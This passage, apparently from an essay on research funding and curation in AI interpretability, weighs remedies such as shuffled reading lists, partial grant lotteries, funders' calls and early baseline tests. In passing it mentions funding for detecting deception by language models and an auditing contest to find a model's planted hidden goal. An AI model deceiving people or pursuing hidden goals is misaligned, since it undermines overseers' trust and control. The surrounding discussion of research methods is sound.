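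People who disagree about concentration in interpretability may therefore disagree mostly about q₁ − q₂, or how sure they are that the favourite is better. A cascade distorts this judgement. A hundred people using a method looks like strong evidence that q₁ is high, so concentration seems more justified as it increases.

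## Ways to keep alternative approaches alive

People often treat a method's popularity as evidence that it works, so a field can neglect the alternatives without noticing. Researchers and funders have suggested or tried several remedies, but almost nobody has tested them in interpretability, so most of the evidence comes from other sciences.

### Agendas with many authors

A list of open problems by one person spreads that person's mistakes, so it makes sense for a group to write one. Lee Sharkey and colleagues did this in "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". The 29 authors include nine academics, six people from the safety organisation Apollo Research, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. Apollo wrote the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that paid for the work and commented on drafts. Sharkey, then at Apollo, managed the project and combined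 the authors' views.

The authors partly overlap with the field's existing curators. They include Neel Nanda, his former scholar Arthur Conmy, and Jack Lindsey, whose team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also include Stephen Casper, an early critic whom DeepMind's team later credited, and academics such as Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva. Dan Hendrycks, who thinks the field's basic approach is misguided, is not an author.

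The review describes disagreement only in general terms. It notes at the start that its views may not be those of any individual author. On whether researchers should pursue understanding for its own sake or practical results, it presents both positions with phrases such as "some argue", cites outside papers, and recommends doing both, so readers can't tell which of its 29 authors favoured which side. By the end of the year, Nanda and Leo Gao were publicly arguing about much the same question.

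Authors could preserve their disagreements about research problems by rating each problem privately, so that they don't copy one another, and then publishing all the ratings. This would take an afternoon. Suppose ten authors rate two problems on a ten-point scale. Everyone gives the first problem a 6, while five people give the second a 10 and five give it a 2. Both average 6, but a funder who wants to support neglected ideas should be more interested in the second, because half the experts think it is excellent.

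A joint agenda mainly affects what people believe is promising. The one by Sharkey and colleagues drew attention to some gaps, including that the vast majority of mechanistic research had studied just three families of models, so nobody knew how well the findings applied to others. Nobody seems to have measured whether it led readers to change their projects. The main danger is that a newcomer will assume its 29 authors reached the same views independently, when they negotiated the text together.

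### Reforms to lists and feeds

Curators can also improve their lists with little effort by stating their selection criteria, dating each revision, and naming the work they considered but left out. Nanda already states his preferences and marks outdated lists.

If curators named the work they rejected and explained why, readers could judge their reasons. For example, when Hendrycks left interpretability out of his 2021 guide to research problems, a sentence explaining why would have given supporters of interpretability an argument to answer. But a public rejection by a famous researcher might harm an approach more than silence would. Curators could reduce this risk by saying what result would change their minds.

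Of these reforms, randomising the order of lists has the best evidence. The researchers who studied the NBER's weekly email suggested it on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. They reported that papers listed first received about 30 per cent more views. If every subscriber received 20 papers in a different random order, each paper would come first for about one subscriber in 20, so every paper would gain an average of about 1.5 per cent more views from first place.

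A reading list on a web page could shuffle its papers with a few lines of code. The curator's order may contain useful information, though, so it would be better to shuffle only papers that the curator considers about equally good. Shuffling doesn't help papers that aren't on the list, and papers on neglected approaches usually aren't.

Adding curators helps only if they choose different papers. AK also shared most of the papers that Aran Komatsuzaki shared, so Komatsuzaki's account added only about 450 to AK's 9,171. A second curator would add more variety by covering a different literature, such as the computational linguistics papers missing from many guides to mechanistic interpretability.

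Weissburg and colleagues urged curators to share a wider range of techniques, authors and institutions. They also proposed a workshop on how research spreads, a panel of curators and researchers, and talks with conference chairs about the slow pace of publication. They did not test any of these proposals, which mostly rely on goodwill. They found that the two accounts they studied consistently focused on papers from American institutions, although many affiliations were missing. Among first authors whose gender software could guess, about 80 per cent were men, close to the 77 per cent among people who had recently earned computing doctorates. Sharing work by a wider range of authors may be fairer without producing a wider range of methods. In 2024, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all working on sparse autoencoders.

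### The price of a new direction

Funders can pay for work that no curator recommends, but getting established scientists to change topics is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health, which offer money for research on particular topics. He estimated how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and the topic's similarity to their earlier work.

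Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers called that a qualitatively small difference. The figures imply a baseline of about $330,000 a year.

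The money may still be well spent. In the earlier version, Myers judged the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research to be about equal. In the published version, he concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than offset the extra cost.

Interpretability researchers should need less money than biologists to change topics, because few of them have laboratories to re-equip. Newcomers should need the least, since they have no earlier topic to give up. A funder that wants to support an unfashionable method would therefore probably do better to pay several newcomers to start on it than to persuade one established researcher to switch.

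A prize might cost less than either, since prizewinning topics grew at about the same rate whether the prize money was large or small. The prizes may not have caused that growth, however. Prizes also reward work already done, so they come too late for an approach that nobody has tried.

### Partial lotteries

Experts who assess grant proposals may also favour fashionable methods. In a partial lottery, they reject the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the good ones. Small differences in the experts' opinions then have less influence on which projects get funded.

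The Austrian Science Fund uses a partial lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for risky research. The jury, which does not see applicants' names, funds some proposals outright and enters others in a draw. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reported that applicants with more novel past research were more likely to win under the lottery, and concluded that the lottery favoured novelty. A fair draw cannot favour anyone, so any advantage these applicants had in the draw itself was luck. A lottery can stop a jury from favouring researchers with many citations, but it cannot select the more original researchers from those in the draw.

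Their survey also provides no evidence that the lottery itself selected for risky ideas. Among applicants the jury funded outright, 57 per cent strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 per cent of those in the draw and 40 per cent of those the jury rejected. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for the programme as a whole is better. Citations varied more among its projects than among the fund's ordinary grants, as one would expect from risky research. About a fifth of grant holders said their original approach had failed, though Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the figure at about a quarter. Most had no trouble publishing. Small grants, anonymous applications and an open tolerance of failure might have produced all these results without a lottery.

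The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a similar trial in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70 per cent. The share of awards going to Asian or Asian British researchers rose from 11 to 17 per cent, but their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 per cent, so most of the change came from who applied. The results do not cover the topics that people proposed.

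Lotteries may not make applicants bolder. Vingre and colleagues note that 69 per cent of applicants surveyed in a New Zealand programme said the lottery had not changed how they approached their proposals. Lotteries can also make funding decisions seem less legitimate. In Austria, 81 per cent of grant holders but only 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants considered the draw acceptable, and about half of each group thought it increased the risk of funding poor research.

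Lotteries also let researchers measure the effects of grants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers in New Zealand for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. The result for citations was similarly uncertain.

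An interpretability funder could use the same method to study how grants affect researchers' choice of topic. Two years after a draw, it could ask winners and losers whether they had pursued their ideas. If most losers had done so anyway, the grants would have added little variety. Most Austrian grant holders said they would not have pursued their ideas without the money, but they have an incentive to say so.

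### Three calls for proposals

Funders have started to look for alternatives to the most popular interpretability methods. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on 21 areas of safety research in 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it invited new ways to find the features inside models, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders". It admitted that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for proposals to design more readable models, although Gao's team at OpenAI later got some of its best results from a version of that idea.

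The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a fund whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups questions by discipline to attract people from other fields. It explains that some areas have more detail mainly because AISI's staff and collaborators have worked on them. It also refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas, which would lead newcomers back to the field's existing curators.

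Schmidt Sciences ran a narrower pilot in 2026, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect or reduce deception by language models. It wanted tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights, and it excluded research on autoencoder designs unless the research tested their effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded work on predicting how models generalise and on using AI for science unless applicants linked the work to deception. A review it had funded in 2025 listed similar aims among the field's goals. In spring 2026, Schmidt Sciences also offered up to $5 million per project in a call for broader research on trustworthy AI.

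| Call | Where it spread effort | Where it concentrated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alternatives to sparse autoencoders | Areas familiar to its evaluators |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Questions for many disciplines | Areas its staff and collaborators had studied |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Any method that helps with deception | Deception only |

These funders encouraged variety in methods more than in goals. Lie detection also comes first in UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the fund's list of interpretability problems. Favoring varied methods is sensible if deception is the greatest danger, because a company would want several detectors that fail in different ways. But a danger that none of the funders has thought of may get no money.

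Calls for proposals show only what funders asked for. A better test would compare the methods in winning projects with those in all applications. It also matters whether the support lasts. The UK AISI fund said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so researchers who used its money to try an unusual approach may have to return to a popular one to get their next grant.

### Testing the favourite sooner

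Comparing a new method with simple ones early on can show researchers that they need alternatives. The best evidence that such tests change what interpretability researchers work on is that DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after its own performed worse than linear probes. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues warned that missing or misleading comparisons could leave later research based on false assumptions. They added that a new method doesn't always have to come out ahead in these comparisons, because one that comes close may soon improve.

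That is a fair point, but people could use it to excuse a method indefinitely. A funder could require an early comparison without requiring the method to win it. Applicants who want to improve a popular method would spend their first month running the best simple alternative, publish both results, and give a date by which they expect to close any gap. This would take a month per project and might occasionally discourage a good idea that performs poorly at first.

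Shared tasks divide the work of such comparisons among research groups. Teams in the BlackboxNLP competition tested their methods on the same problems, though only four entered. If a shared task's scores are unreliable, as Chanin found with some of the standard tests for autoencoders, they can mislead every group at once.

In auditing games, such as Anthropic's contest to find a model's hidden goal, the teams don't know the answer, so they can't adjust their methods to produce it. But with so few teams, nobody can tell how much of a team's result came from its tool and how much from its members' skill.

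Organisers could assign tools to teams at random, but they would need many more teams. If a tool raised a team's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, a study would need about 93 teams with the tool and 93 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could recruit that many people. AI agents could play that many games, but a tool that helps an agent might not help a person. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that emerges by accident.

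Negative results are useful only if other people can find them. A journal or workshop that accepted short reports might have publicized the MATS group's early success with difference in means, which appeared only as a figure in another paper. Schmidt Sciences invited one kind of negative result, evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability methods at steering. BlackboxNLP's 2026 reproducibility challenge gave researchers another reason to check old claims. The main risk is that researchers will publish failures that occurred because they used a method poorly, so reviewers should check that the researchers put as much effort into that method as into the alternative.

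Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that bridging the divide between the mechanistic and NLP communities would help science progress. The two communities' workshops could exchange reviewers, so that each paper has one reviewer from the other community who might recognise an old method or a missing baseline. This would take up some of the reviewers' time but would not require the workshops to merge. Merging could reduce the variety of approaches, and two communities with different habits are less likely to make the same mistakes.

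### Whether a small field can afford variety

An obvious objection to supporting alternative approaches is that interpretability has too few people to divide among them. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on that part of the field. If a tenth of them were spread across ten alternatives, each would get only one or two people, too few for a fair test.

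The risk of spreading researchers too thin is a good reason to support two or three alternatives with about five people each, and to decide in advance when to test them. It is a weaker reason to oppose variety itself, because many of the remedies require hardly anyone to change what they work on. Curators can explain their omissions and authors can publish their disagreements while everyone keeps working on the same methods. Comparing a method with a simple baseline may take one person a few months.

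When explaining its research agenda, UK AISI argued that researchers could work on many parts of the alignment problem at once if someone mapped how the parts fit together. This would help prevent duplicated work. But dividing a problem into parts doesn't ensure that anyone has a second method for the most important part.

The objection is strongest when a team has one narrow question and a close deadline. If six people are building a monitor that a company needs in three months, moving two of them to an untested method could leave the company without one. Funders can support alternatives elsewhere in the field without breaking up such a team.

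### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | What it mainly affects | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled lists | Reading | Almost random list positions changed views and citations |
| Early tests against simple methods | Beliefs about what is promising | DeepMind cut back on autoencoders after such tests |
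| Targeted funding | Which projects people can afford | Scientists responded to money, but much more to similarity with their past work |
| Prizes | Beliefs about what is promising | Winning topics grew faster than matched topics |
| Partial lotteries | Who gets funding | Applicants became more diverse in one programme; no evidence on topics |
| Auditing games | Beliefs about which tools work | One contest between a few teams |
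| Joint agendas, stated criteria, more curators, shared reviewers | Reading and beliefs | Arguments and examples only |

Shuffling a list has the strongest evidence of these remedies, but it is probably not the most useful, because it only moves attention among papers that a curator has already chosen. Early tests have less evidence, but it comes from interpretability research and concerns what people decided to work on. The tests also take few enough resources that a funder could require them in a random half of its grants and see whether those researchers dropped weak methods sooner.
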